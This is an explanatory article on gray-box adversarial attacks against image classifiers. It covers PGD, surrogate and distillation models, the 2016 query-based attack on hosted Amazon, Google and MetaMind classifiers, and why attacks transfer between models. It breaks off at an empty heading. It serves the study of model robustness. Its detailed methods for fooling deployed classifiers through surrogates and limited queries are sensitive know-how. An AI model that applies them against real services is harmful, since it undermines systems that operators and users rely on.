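# Gray-box adversarial attacks: partial knowledge of the target and calibrated surrogate models

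## What a gray-box attacker knows and lacks

In a gray-box adversarial attack, the attacker tries to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer while knowing only part of the system, and has to guess or rebuild the rest. A white-box attacker knows everything about the target, including its weights (the numbers set during training), while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. All three alter the inputs to a trained model, unlike attackers who corrupt the data on which a model trains.

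Adversarial attacks are older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces them back to 1988 and notes that by 2004 researchers had found ways past the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently used a model's gradients to build misleading inputs, for neural networks as well as simpler models. One group coined the term "adversarial example" for an input changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong.

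The best-known picture of an adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Adding a faint pattern to a photograph changed the image classifier GoogLeNet's label from "panda" to "gibbon", according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review that reprints the picture. The pattern moved each value by 0.007 on the scale GoogLeNet uses internally, which is about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, and a person can't see the difference.

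Goodfellow and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to many small changes adding up. A linear model multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and sums the products. If an attacker shifts every value by $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the sum rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. The total effect grows with $n$ even though no value moves by more than $\epsilon$, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. Random noise of the same size does very little because its contributions cancel on average. The attacker therefore needs the right direction, which depends on the weights.

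### Computing the attack

In a deep network, the gradient plays the role that the signs of the weights play in a linear model. Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss, which grows as the answer of a model with weights $\theta$ to the input $x$ moves away from the correct label $y$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel makes the answer worse. The simplest attack changes all pixels in that direction in a single step of size $\epsilon$. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that this method was built for speed and reports that many smaller steps do better.

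The standard many-step version is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update that most later work uses:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^t} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image and $x^t$ the altered image after $t$ steps. At each step the attacker computes the gradient at the current image, keeps only its signs, and moves every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the allowed changes. Its size is the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, often 8/255, so no pixel value may move more than 8 levels on a scale of 255. The projection $\Pi$ pulls back any pixel that has gone over the limit. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the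 budget and repeats the step. To obtain one particular wrong answer $t^*$, the attacker replaces $y$ with $t^*$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for that label.

PGD is a good benchmark because it seldom gets stuck at a poor solution. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were tightly bunched, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better.

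But the formula contains $\theta$, so an attacker without the weights cannot evaluate it on the target and has to compute the gradient on another model. The same paper gives an idea of how much this weakens the attack. It describes a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, that was hardened by training on adversarial examples. The network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attackers with access to its weights, and 64% against attackers who had to work on a different network.

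### The target as a pipeline

"The weights" is also too coarse a description of what an attacker may be missing. A deployed image classifier usually runs several stages in a row:

image → preprocessing → input normalisation → backbone → head → output

An attacker can know one stage exactly and another not at all.

**Preprocessing** covers the fixed steps that come before the model, such as resizing, cropping and compression. An attacker may find the accepted formats and sizes in a service's documentation, or the whole procedure in a published paper or code repository, and can test guesses by sending images and observing the outputs. An error in reproducing these steps can make an otherwise perfect attack fail. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (Cornelius, Das and colleagues, 2019) describes an accidental example involving SHIELD, a defence that compresses images before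 classifying them. Adversarial images that fooled one implementation of SHIELD failed against the public one, although both used the same compression and model parameters. The public code also cropped each image to its centre during evaluation, a step that programmers normally switch off after training. Disabling the crop made the images work again. Further experiments showed that this unnoticed crop accounted for a significant part of the robustness reported in the original SHIELD paper.

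**Input normalisation** subtracts a fixed mean from the pixel values and divides the result by a fixed standard deviation. Public models usually come with a configuration file that lists both constants, so an attacker who has identified the model can generally look them up. An attacker with the wrong constants feeds the substitute model a differently scaled picture and may misjudge the size of the permitted change, because that size depends on the pixel scale. The smallest step of an 8-bit image is about 0.004 (1/255) when pixel values run from 0 to 1, but 0.007 in the panda example, because GoogLeNet converts pixels to a different scale.

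The **backbone** is the large pre-trained part that turns an input into features, a list of numbers describing its content. It is expensive to train, and Vassilev and colleagues observe that organisations increasingly use pre-trained models directly or fine-tune them (train them further on their own task). Public repositories hold many such models in full. A company may name its backbone in papers, model descriptions or licence notices. If it doesn't, an attacker can compare the service's behaviour with that of public models. An attacker who identifies the backbone may know it fully, or may know only its starting point if fine-tuning has changed the weights.

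The **head** is the small trained part that turns features into the final answer. Operators usually train it on their own data and have little reason to publish it. Its task is harder to hide, because the documentation or the model's outputs reveal the possible answers. An attacker can then count the categories the head must separate and collect examples of each.

The **output** that the user receives is either a label alone or a label with confidence scores, and anyone with an account can see which. Scores carry more information per query, so Vassilev and colleagues sort black-box attacks by whether the attacker gets scores or only the final label. The output is also the only stage that the operator can make less visible without retraining anything.

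Some parts of a model are easier to keep secret than others. Cornelius and colleagues note that an operator can keep the weights confidential by running the model behind a cloud interface or in protected hardware. They think hiding the architecture or the defence is less effective, because so few are known that an attacker could try them all.

### Several meanings of one word

Papers differ on which parts of this pipeline a gray-box attacker knows. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017), which gives one of the older definitions, writes the target as $h(g(x))$: a transformation $g$ meant to remove adversarial changes, followed by a classifier $h$. Its gray-box attacker knows $h$ completely, including the weights, but is unaware of $g$. More recently, *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*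 (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which studies systems that recognise a wireless device by tiny flaws in its transmitter, splits the term into two settings, GB1 and GB2.

| Definition | The attacker has | The attacker lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Architecture and weights of the classifier | The defence in front of it |
| Cornelius and colleagues, first level | Architecture, the defence and its settings, weights of some of the four models | Weights of the other models |
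| Cornelius and colleagues, second level | Architecture, the defence and its settings | All weights, the training procedure |
| Cornelius and colleagues, third level | Architecture | All weights, the defence and its settings |
| Ma and colleagues, GB1 | The model | The training data |
| Ma and colleagues, GB2 | The training data | The structure of the model |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Anything between black-box and white-box, for instance the architecture, or the model with its weights, or similar data and the feature representation | Correspondingly the weights, or the training data, or other parts |

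The attackers in the first row and the third level of SHIELD are alike only in knowing the architecture and not knowing the defence. Only one of them has the classifier's weights, so results from the two settings do not measure the same thing.

Guo and colleagues tested their attacker on ResNet-50, a common image classifier, with photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories. Without a defence, nearly all attacks succeeded. When the system averaged its predictions over 30 random crops, a step the attacker had not allowed for, it classified 40 to 60% of the attacked images correctly, against 76% of clean ones. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) circumvented their more elaborate transformations by averaging gradients over the random choices and substituting an approximation where no gradient existed. Guo and colleagues had hoped these transformations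 would work even against an attacker who knew them, because they were random and had no usable gradient. Much of the protection had instead come from what the attacker did not know or had not yet worked out how to handle.

That study's second experiment used adversarial images computed on the ordinary ResNet-50 to attack a ResNet-50 retrained on transformed images. The study calls this attack black-box, but it is gray-box by NIST's criteria, because the attacker's network has the same architecture as the target and was trained on the same collection of photographs. Mądry and colleagues likewise put an attacker who knows the rough architecture and the training set under "black box/transfer". Readers comparing success rates across papers have to check the set-up, because the label is not a reliable guide to what the attacker knows.

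Of these studies, the SHIELD study best shows how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker, because it keeps the defence fixed and removes information step by step. The defence applies randomised compression to the input, then takes a vote among four networks, each retrained on images compressed at a different quality. The attackers ran 20 steps of PGD on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a perturbation limit of 16/255, twice the common one, and targeted the label to which the attacked model gave the lowest probability. With full knowledge, they obtained that label on 64.3% of the images, and accuracy fell from 63.3% to 1.7%.

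Attackers who had the weights of only one of the four networks still reduced accuracy to 20.3%. Attackers who had no weights but knew about the compression had to train their own surrogate networks. They reduced accuracy to 30.3% on average with one surrogate and to 21.4% with four, nearly as low as with one of the real networks. Attackers who knew only the architecture and ignored the compression reduced accuracy to 38.1%. Knowing about the compression therefore lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points for an attacker with one surrogate, and adding three more surrogates lowered it by about another 9.

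However, neither group without weights ever obtained its target label, so their success rate by the study's own measure was 0%. Cornelius and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model gives the chosen wrong label, whereas Guo and colleagues count every image whose predicted label changes. A gray-box attack that is useless for impersonating a particular person can still make a classifier mislabel many images, so it would count as a failure by the first measure and a success by the second. Accuracy can't replace either measure, because it also counts images that the model misclassified before the attack.

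In the radio study, the attacker lacks either the data or the model. Ma and colleagues computed a single disturbance to add to every signal. The attacker in GB1, who knew the model but not the data, did almost as well as one with full knowledge. They attribute this partly to the similarity of the two data sets. The attacker's recordings were separate from the target's but came from the same ten devices, so the attacker's ignorance was mild. It is also not quite clear what "the model" includes. Ma and colleagues attribute the result to similar decision boundaries in the surrogate and target, which suggests that the attacker knew the architecture but trained the weights afresh. In all these experiments, they added the disturbance directly to the classifier's input, after the signal processing, so they did not test how ignorance of the earlier stages would affect an attacker.

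NIST's definition is the broadest. Vassilev and colleagues count knowledge of the training data as part of white-box knowledge, so someone who has the model and all its weights but not the data is a gray-box attacker. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on computer vision, require only knowledge of the architecture and parameters, so they would call the same person a white-box attacker. The survey's definition is more practical for the attacks discussed here, because the PGD formula doesn't use training data, and an attacker with the complete pipeline and its weights can run PGD directly on the target. An attacker who is missing some of the weights needs a second model. How often real attackers are in that position is disputed.

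### Surrogates and how to judge them

That second model is the surrogate model, which the attacker has full access to and uses in place of the target to compute the attack. The attacker runs PGD with the surrogate's weights $\theta_s$ instead of $\theta$, then gives the finished image to the target. An adversarial example computed on a surrogate transfers if it succeeds on the target.

Attacks do not always transfer between models, and they can transfer better in one direction than the other. Goodfellow and colleagues compared two networks that read handwritten digits, one trained in the ordinary way and one hardened by training on adversarial examples. Attacks computed on the ordinary network caused the hardened network to misread 19.6% of the digits. Attacks computed on the hardened network caused the ordinary one to misread 40.9%, compared with 89.4% for a direct attack on such a network.

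An attacker who can query the target may use the responses to improve the surrogate. The query budget is the number of inputs the attacker can send, which may be limited by price, rate limits or the risk of detection. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Such attacks generally have to repeat the search for each new image. An attacker who uses queries to improve a surrogate can afterwards compute any number of attacks on it without contacting the target.

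Distillation means training one model to reproduce the outputs of another. If $f$ is the target and $s$ the surrogate, the attacker collects the answers $f(x)$ for a set of inputs and adjusts the weights of $s$ until $s(x)$ is close to $f(x)$. The inputs need no human labels, because the target's answers serve as labels. When the target returns scores, the surrogate can also learn how the target ranks the other answers.

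Fidelity is how often the surrogate gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong. Accuracy is how often a model's answers are correct. Suppose both models label 90 of 100 images correctly. If they make the same ten mistakes, fidelity is 100%; if they make their mistakes on different images, it is 80%. Correcting the target's errors therefore makes a surrogate more accurate but lowers its fidelity. Even with perfect fidelity on a set of ordinary images, the surrogate's gradients on those images can differ from the target's, which matters because PGD uses gradients to choose its perturbations.

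A calibrated surrogate is a model that the attacker has adjusted to match what they know or have observed about the target. The attacker might use the same resizing, normalisation and backbone, and train the head until its outputs agree with the target's. "Calibrated" also has an older, unrelated meaning in machine learning, where a classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, predictions made with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. A surrogate that closely matches an overconfident target will be overconfident too, and therefore poorly calibrated in this older sense.

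Attackers have three main ways to fit a surrogate, and they often combine them. They can fine-tune a public pre-trained model, ideally the one the target uses, on data for the target's task. They can generate synthetic inputs to replace training data they can't obtain. They can also use distillation, training the surrogate on outputs they collect by querying the target.

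## Training a surrogate from queries: the 2016 attack on hosted classifiers

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) made surrogates well known with an attack that trains a surrogate using only the target's answers. The researchers tested it on image classifiers hosted by Amazon, Google and MetaMind, an online deep-learning service. They sent images to each model and trained a surrogate on the labels it returned. The hosted models then misclassified most of the adversarial examples computed on the surrogate. The researchers attacked only models in their own accounts and informed the three companies.

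Attackers had used stand-in models before the 2016 attack, but in most of the earlier attacks that Papernot and colleagues discuss, the attacker had to collect and label a separate training set, which is expensive when a deep network needs tens of thousands of examples. Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, credit both Papernot and colleagues and an earlier group with the idea of taking the labels from the target. The 2016 paper added a method for generating the training images and a test on models whose inner workings the attackers could not see.

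### What the attackers knew

Papernot and colleagues call their attack black-box because the attacker doesn't know the target's architecture, weights or training data. The attacker does know the task: if the target classifies handwritten digits, the attacker knows that the inputs are small greyscale images and the outputs are the digits 0 to 9. The attacker also starts with 100 or 150 example digits. Papernot and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker needs "some partial knowledge" of the input and output, which is enough to choose a suitable kind of network.

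Others would count this as a good deal of knowledge. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of ten years of research on such attacks, objects to the idea of an attacker with zero knowledge, because anyone who knows that a network sorts pictures of animals also knows that it was trained on such pictures and that its input features are pixels. An attacker who starts with digits from the same collection as the training set has both similar data and the feature representation, which NIST counts as gray-box knowledge. Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2016 paper, notes in his lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that many papers called black-box allow some gray-box access.

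Papernot and colleagues used only labels and discarded the probabilities that Amazon's service returned, although NIST's taxonomy describes their queries as score-based. They did have an advantage over an outside attacker, because they had uploaded the training images themselves and so knew the exact size and pixel scale that each hosted model expected.

### Making new images from old ones

The attack builds its training set in a loop:

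1. The attacker collects a small seed set $S_0$ of ordinary inputs, for instance ten images of each digit, and picks an architecture for the surrogate.
2. The attacker sends the target every image in the set that has no label yet and records the answers.
3. The attacker trains the surrogate from scratch on all the labelled images.
4. The attacker makes one new image from each image in the set, adds the new images to the set and returns to step 2.

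The new images come from the surrogate's derivatives. A surrogate $F$ for digits turns an image $x$ into ten scores. Its Jacobian $J_F(x)$ is a matrix with one row per score and one column per pixel, and each entry gives the rate at which one score changes as one pixel gets brighter. The set for the next round is

$$S_{\rho+1} = \{x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sign}(J_F(x)[\tilde{O}(x)]) : x \in S_\rho\} \cup S_\rho$$

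where $\rho$ counts the rounds and $\tilde{O}(x)$ is the label that the target gave to $x$. The square brackets select the row of the Jacobian for that label. The attacker keeps only the signs in this row and moves every pixel by $\lambda$, which was 0.1 in most of the experiments, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Papernot and colleagues call the method Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. The calculation resembles one step of PGD, but the attacker uses the result to learn about the target and not yet to fool it.

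If the target labels an image as a 3, the step changes the pixels to raise the surrogate's score for 3. If the target then labels the new image as an 8, the surrogate's boundary between 3s and 8s is in the wrong place, and the next round of training can correct it. Each query tests a direction in which the surrogate's output changes quickly, where errors matter.

Random images are much less useful. A 28-by-28-pixel image with 256 grey levels can take $256^{784}$ forms, and hardly any of them look like digits. When Papernot and colleagues chose their queries with Gaussian noise, the surrogates failed to learn, probably because noise does not resemble the inputs the target was built for. Hashemi and colleagues later trained useful surrogates on images with random noise added, but their attacker could read the target's raw scores, which shift even when the label stays the same.

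As long as $\lambda$ is positive, each step of the formula moves an image further into the class the surrogate assigns it and away from the boundary. After a few rounds, pixel values also go beyond black or white, and the attacker has to clip them. Papernot and colleagues therefore tried reversing the sign of $\lambda$ every three rounds. After nine rounds, a deep surrogate gave the same label as a deep target on 89.28% of test digits, compared with 78.01% without the reversals.

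### Counting the queries

Each round adds one new image for every image in the set, so the set doubles. After $\rho$ rounds, $n$ seeds have grown to $n \cdot 2^\rho$ images, and the target has to label each of them once. A hundred seeds grow to 800 images after three rounds and 6,400 after six, which is also the number of queries Papernot and colleagues report.

Ten rounds would take 102,400 queries. For attackers with a smaller query budget, an economical version of the attack lets the set double for the first $\sigma$ rounds and then adds only $\kappa$ new images per round. It picks the images to step from by reservoir sampling, a standard way of drawing a fixed number of items from a list so that each has the same chance. The total becomes

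$$n \cdot 2^\sigma + \kappa(\rho - \sigma)$$

An attack that starts with 100 seed images and doubles the set in each of the first three rounds uses 800 queries. Each later round adds 400 new images, so six rounds take 2,000 queries in total and ten take 3,600.

The saving reduces fidelity somewhat. The deep surrogate's agreement with its target fell from 89.28% to 82.90%, which is still better than the basic method. The drop was larger, from 61.10% to 48.62%, when the target was a decision tree, which classifies by a series of yes-or-no tests and has no smooth boundary to follow. For that target, the basic method reached 62.75% and did better than either refinement.

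Recovering a target's weights takes far more queries than imitating its decisions. Papernot and colleagues compare their attack with an earlier one that needed 108,200 queries to extract the 2,225 parameters of a small network. Their surrogates had more than 100,000 parameters but needed 2,000 queries, because they only had to approximate the target's behaviour.

### Results on the three services

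All three hosted models classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 training images to MetaMind, which spent 36 hours training a network and reported an accuracy of 94.97%. The service did not reveal the architecture or the training method.

The researchers attacked this model with two surrogates. One started from 150 MNIST test images. The other started from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad, to test whether the attack needed data from MNIST. After six rounds, the surrogates classified 81.20% and 67.00% of test digits correctly, far below the target's accuracy. The researchers then altered the 10,000 test images with the single-step attack, changing each pixel by up to 0.3. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the images computed using the MNIST-seeded surrogate and 78.72% of those computed using the hand-drawn one.

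The two rates are close even though the hand-drawn set was also smaller, so the attack evidently did not depend on images from the target's own collection. The paper's figure of 6,400 queries matches the 100 hand-drawn seeds. The same rule gives 9,600 queries for 150 seeds, so the better-known 84.24% result probably took 50% more queries than the paper's figure.

For Amazon and Google, the researchers uploaded the MNIST training data again and obtained models with accuracies of 92.17% and 92%. Starting from 100 test images, they trained both deep network surrogates and logistic regression surrogates. Logistic regression is a simple model that computes each score from a weighted sum of the pixels. The perturbation limit was again 0.3. The table gives the share of the 10,000 altered images that each service misclassified.

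| Queries | Amazon, deep surrogate | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, deep surrogate | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 (sign reversal and reservoir sampling) | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The deep surrogates improved with more queries, but on Amazon the logistic regression surrogate barely improved after 800 queries. This is likely because Amazon's hosted model was also a logistic regression, which the researchers learned from its online documentation. They could not find out what kind of model Google used.

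Such models are easy to attack even without queries. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained five logistic regression models on separate sets of 10,000 digits in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, a companion paper that reports the same results on Amazon and Google. With the same limit of 0.3, more than 94% of the adversarial examples computed on one model also fooled another. An attacker with 10,000 labelled digits, which the queries replaced, and a correct guess about the type of model might therefore have done nearly as well against Amazon without contacting it. Goodfellow adds that attackers who imitate the target can improve their chances by putting in more work, whereas those who train only on their own data depend partly on luck.

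The percentages include digits that the models misclassified even without alteration. The error rate on unaltered digits was about 5% for MetaMind, based on its reported accuracy, and 8% for Amazon and Google.

### Surrogates with a different architecture

An attacker who does not know the target's architecture has to guess it. To measure the effect of a wrong guess, Papernot and colleagues trained their own digit classifier as the target and attacked it with nine surrogates. Each surrogate started from 150 seeds and went through six rounds. The target had two convolutional layers, which scan an image with small filters, followed by two ordinary layers of 200 units, and one surrogate had the same design. The perturbation limit was 0.4.

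| Surrogate | Adversarial examples that the target misread |
|---|---|
| Same architecture as the target | 75.74% |
| Five others with at least one convolutional layer | 61.17% to 65.95% |
| Three without convolutional layers | 43.48% to 54.45% |

Knowing the target's exact architecture helped at a perturbation of 0.4, the most that Papernot and colleagues advise using if the changes are to stay inconspicuous. At that size, the matching surrogate was about 10 points ahead of the next best and 32 points ahead of the worst. Knowing only that the target was probably convolutional also helped, and anyone could have guessed that from the task. Papernot and colleagues still conclude that the choice of architecture has a limited effect, pointing out that the eight mismatched surrogates level off at 72 to 80% with larger perturbations.

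A surrogate's accuracy did not reliably predict how effective its attacks were. One of the networks without convolutional layers classified 71.25% of test digits correctly but produced the least effective attacks of the nine, whereas the surrogate with hand-drawn seeds had done well against MetaMind with only 67.00% accuracy.

The direction of the gradients seems to matter more. Papernot and colleagues compared the signs of the surrogate's gradient with those of the target's, pixel by pixel. The signs agreed more often in the centre of the image, where the digit is, and agreement grew over the rounds. Surrogates that produced less effective attacks agreed with the target on fewer pixels. A statistical test ruled out chance agreement for all nine surrogates, but it does little to predict which will work best, since the surrogate with the target's own architecture had the lowest score.

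A surrogate can be more useful to an attacker than the target's own weights. Gradient masking defences make a model's gradients useless to an attacker but leave its decisions largely unchanged. Papernot and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples with changes of up to 0.15 and then attacked it with changes of up to 0.3. A single-step attack succeeded on 10.12% of images when computed from the network's own gradients and on 38.54% when computed from a surrogate's. The surrogate had learned the target's decisions without its misleading gradients. Training the network on changes of up to 0.3 reduced the surrogate attack's success to 1.31%, so this defence worked against changes of the size it was trained for.

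### Small images and large perturbations

A limit of 0.3 lets each pixel change by about 76 levels out of 255, nearly ten times the common budget of 8/255. Papernot and colleagues report that people could still recognise the digits, a weaker condition than not noticing the change. The attack also needed a large limit to succeed often. Against the researchers' own digit classifier, a surrogate with the same architecture succeeded on 85.22% of images with a limit of 0.5 but on only 22.35% with a limit of 0.25, still about eight times the common budget.

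The attackers also did not control which wrong label an image received, so making a 3 pass for a 7 would have required a different method. As they increased the perturbation, MetaMind's model began to label most images as 4s or 8s. At a perturbation limit of 0.25, for example, it classified 89% of the altered 3s as 8s.

The digits are also an easy case in terms of queries. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) lists the scale of the target model and its data among the factors to compare when judging such attacks. Papernot and colleagues moved one step up in scale by attacking their own classifier for 43 kinds of German traffic sign, which used colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. They used 500 or 1,000 seeds because these images contain about four times as many values as the digits, and the target misclassified 64.24% to 69.03% of the adversarial examples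 at a limit of 0.3. By the doubling rule, six rounds from 1,000 seeds take 64,000 queries, more than the 35,000 images in the target's own training set. Starting with ten seeds for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the same six rounds would take 640,000. Reservoir sampling would reduce that number, and later attacks replace collected seeds with images from a generator network, but the 2016 experiments did not try either on large photographs.

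The hosted models are also dated. Amazon's took a few minutes to train, and both it and Google's misclassified about one in twelve unaltered digits. Their failure rates under attack are therefore a poor guide to how well later cloud services, which other researchers have since measured, would resist attack.

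## Why attacks carry over from some surrogates and not others

An attack transfers if a change that raises the surrogate's loss also raises the target's. For small changes, this depends on the gradients of the two models rather than their accuracy, which fits the 2016 finding that a surrogate with only 67% accuracy could still produce effective attacks.

### What a borrowed gradient is worth

Let $g$ be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the image, and $\hat{g}$ the gradient of the surrogate's loss. A small change $\delta$ to the image raises the target's loss by roughly $\delta \cdot g$, the sum over all pixels of each pixel's change times the target's gradient at that pixel. An attacker who has only $\hat{g}$ picks the change that makes $\delta \cdot \hat{g}$ as large as the perturbation budget allows.

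With a Euclidean budget, the squares of all the pixel changes may add up to at most $\epsilon^2$. The attacker's best change then points along $\hat{g}$ and has length $\epsilon$, and the target's loss rises by

$$\Delta \ell \approx \epsilon\,\frac{\hat{g} \cdot g}{\|\hat{g}\|_2} = \epsilon\,\|g\|_2 \cos\theta$$

where $\|g\|_2$ is the length of the target's gradient and $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker would follow $g$ itself and gain $\epsilon\,\|g\|_2$. The cosine is therefore the share of the white-box effect that the surrogate preserves. At a cosine of 0 the attack does nothing to the target, and at a negative cosine it makes the target's answer better.

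PGD usually works with a per-pixel budget, under which the best change moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the surrogate's sign:

$$\Delta \ell \approx \epsilon\; g \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\hat{g})$$

An image of three pixels might have a target gradient of $(0.6, -0.2, 0.1)$ and a surrogate gradient of $(0.5, 0.3, 0.1)$. The surrogate's signs are all positive, so the attacker brightens all three pixels and the target's loss rises by $(0.6 - 0.2 + 0.1)\epsilon = 0.5\epsilon$. A white-box attacker would darken the second pixel instead and gain $(0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1)\epsilon = 0.9\epsilon$, so one wrong sign reduces the gain by nearly half. The cosine between the two gradients is 0.66, so with a Euclidean budget the attacker gains $0.42\epsilon$ out of a possible $0.64\epsilon$.

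If the surrogate had been wrong about the third pixel instead of the second, the attacker would still have gained $0.7\epsilon$. A wrong sign reduces the gain by $2\epsilon$ times the target's sensitivity to that pixel. This may be why Papernot and colleagues could not identify their best surrogates by counting matching signs, since a count gives every pixel the same weight.

The formulas are accurate only while the target's loss is nearly linear. PGD recomputes the surrogate's gradient after every step, so the surrogate's and target's gradients have to agree along the whole path, not only at the original image.

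### Testing the formula

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the Euclidean formula and took two measures from it. The first is the size of the target's input gradients, which limits what an attacker can achieve with any surrogate. The second is gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's and the target's input gradients. They added a third measure, the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given image when the attacker retrains the surrogate on other samples of the same kind of data. If this variance is large, PGD may climb to a peak in the loss that exists only in one particular surrogate.

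They tested these measures on two data sets. One contained the handwritten 8s and 9s from MNIST, with 5,900 images for training the target, a separate 5,900 for the surrogate and 1,000 for testing. The other, DREBIN, contains about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android apps, each described by features such as the permissions it requests. To keep the malware working, the attacker could only add features, up to 30 per app. A third data set, of faces, appears only in their experiments on corrupted training data. The models ranged from linear classifiers to small neural networks, and they trained a complex and a simple version of each type. The simple versions had stronger regularisation, a penalty during training that limits how closely a model fits its training data.

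On both data sets, complex targets had larger input gradients and were easier to attack directly than simple targets of the same type. Attacks built on simple surrogates transferred at higher rates on average, and the loss of these surrogates varied less between training samples. On the digits, surrogates trained on only a fifth of the attacker's data worked about as well as those trained on all of it, so an attacker may need only a small amount of similar data.

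Alignment also behaved as the formula predicts. The higher the cosine between surrogate and target, the more the surrogate's perturbation resembled the white-box one, and the closer the target's error rate came to its rate under a white-box attack. Both correlations were statistically significant. However, calculating the cosine requires the target's gradient, so an outside attacker can't use it to choose a surrogate, and it explains transfer only after the fact. The other two measures only allow comparisons between models of the same type. For instance, the complex logistic regression model had the largest input gradients but was not the easiest to fool.

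### Same labels, different gradients

Even a surrogate with perfect fidelity can have a useless gradient. Suppose each input consists of two numbers that are always equal in ordinary data. The target labels an input by whether the first number is positive, and the surrogate by whether the second is. Fidelity on ordinary data is 100%, but the two gradients are at right angles (cosine 0). An attacker who follows the surrogate's gradient changes only the second number, which has no effect on the target's label.

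To detect the difference, the attacker has to query the target with unusual inputs, such as the synthetic images used in the 2016 attack. More data of the same kind won't help, because the two numbers always vary together in it.

Photographs are redundant, and their labels reveal little about how a model responds to changes that no ordinary photograph contains. Katzir and Elovici (2021) argue in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* that a model's decision boundaries depend on the data, the learning algorithm and luck. A neural network starts training with random weights. Where there are few training examples, the training signal is too weak to move the boundary far from where those weights put it. Two networks with the same architecture and training data can therefore agree on ordinary images but have different boundaries where adversarial examples lie.

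### Smoother surrogates

An attacker can train the surrogate differently without learning anything more about the target. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) examines why surrogates adversarially trained with small perturbations produce attacks that transfer better than those from ordinary models, while training with large perturbations reverses the gain.

They explain this by two effects that pull in opposite directions. Adversarial training makes the surrogate smoother, meaning that its gradient changes less as the image changes. They measure smoothness by $\sigma$, the largest curvature of the loss around an image. Adversarial training minimises the ordinary loss plus the most that a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can add to it. Near a minimum of the loss, that extra term is about

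$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\,\epsilon^2$$

so the training penalises curvature, and does so more heavily as $\epsilon$ grows. A gradient from a smooth surrogate remains a good guide over a longer distance.

Adversarial training also makes the surrogate's gradients less similar to those of ordinary targets. Zhang and colleagues found that as the training budget grows, smoothness improves quickly at first and then levels off, while similarity keeps falling. They suspect that similarity falls because adversarial examples shift the training data away from ordinary images. Their results with data augmentation, which also alters the training images or labels, support this idea. All four augmentation methods they tried reduced gradient similarity and generally made attacks transfer less well. Attacks transferred worst from the augmented surrogates that were most accurate on new images.

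The best results came from combining two other techniques. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights that keep the training loss low even if they are changed slightly. Jacobian regularisation penalises models whose outputs change sharply when the input changes slightly. The table gives success rates at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet. An attack counts as a success if both models classified the original image correctly and both misclassify the altered one.

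| Training of the surrogate | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 target | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 target | ImageNette, VGG-16 target | ImageNette, MobileNetV2 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.9% | 71.4% | 28.7% | 18.3% |
| Heavy augmentation with CutMix, which pastes parts of images into others | 19.5% | 15.7% | 8.9% | 6.7% |
| Adversarial training | 87.8% | 82.7% | 52.1% | 59.3% |
| SAM | 97.5% | 94.1% | 58.7% | 42.3% |
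| SAM with Jacobian regularisation | 98.6% | 96.6% | 76.6% | 73.1% |

Success rates varied greatly with the training method, although the attacker knew the same things about the target in every row. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence that the target is secure, because the attacker may have trained the surrogate badly. Targeted attacks gained even more. Against the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the combination raised the share of images that received the attacker's chosen label from 39.4% to 85.5%.

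These results partly conflict with the advice of Demontis and colleagues to use strongly regularised surrogates. In the 2023 experiments, stronger regularisation made the surrogates smoother, but some of the smoothest did worse than those trained with SAM because their gradients were less like the target's.

### Several surrogates at once

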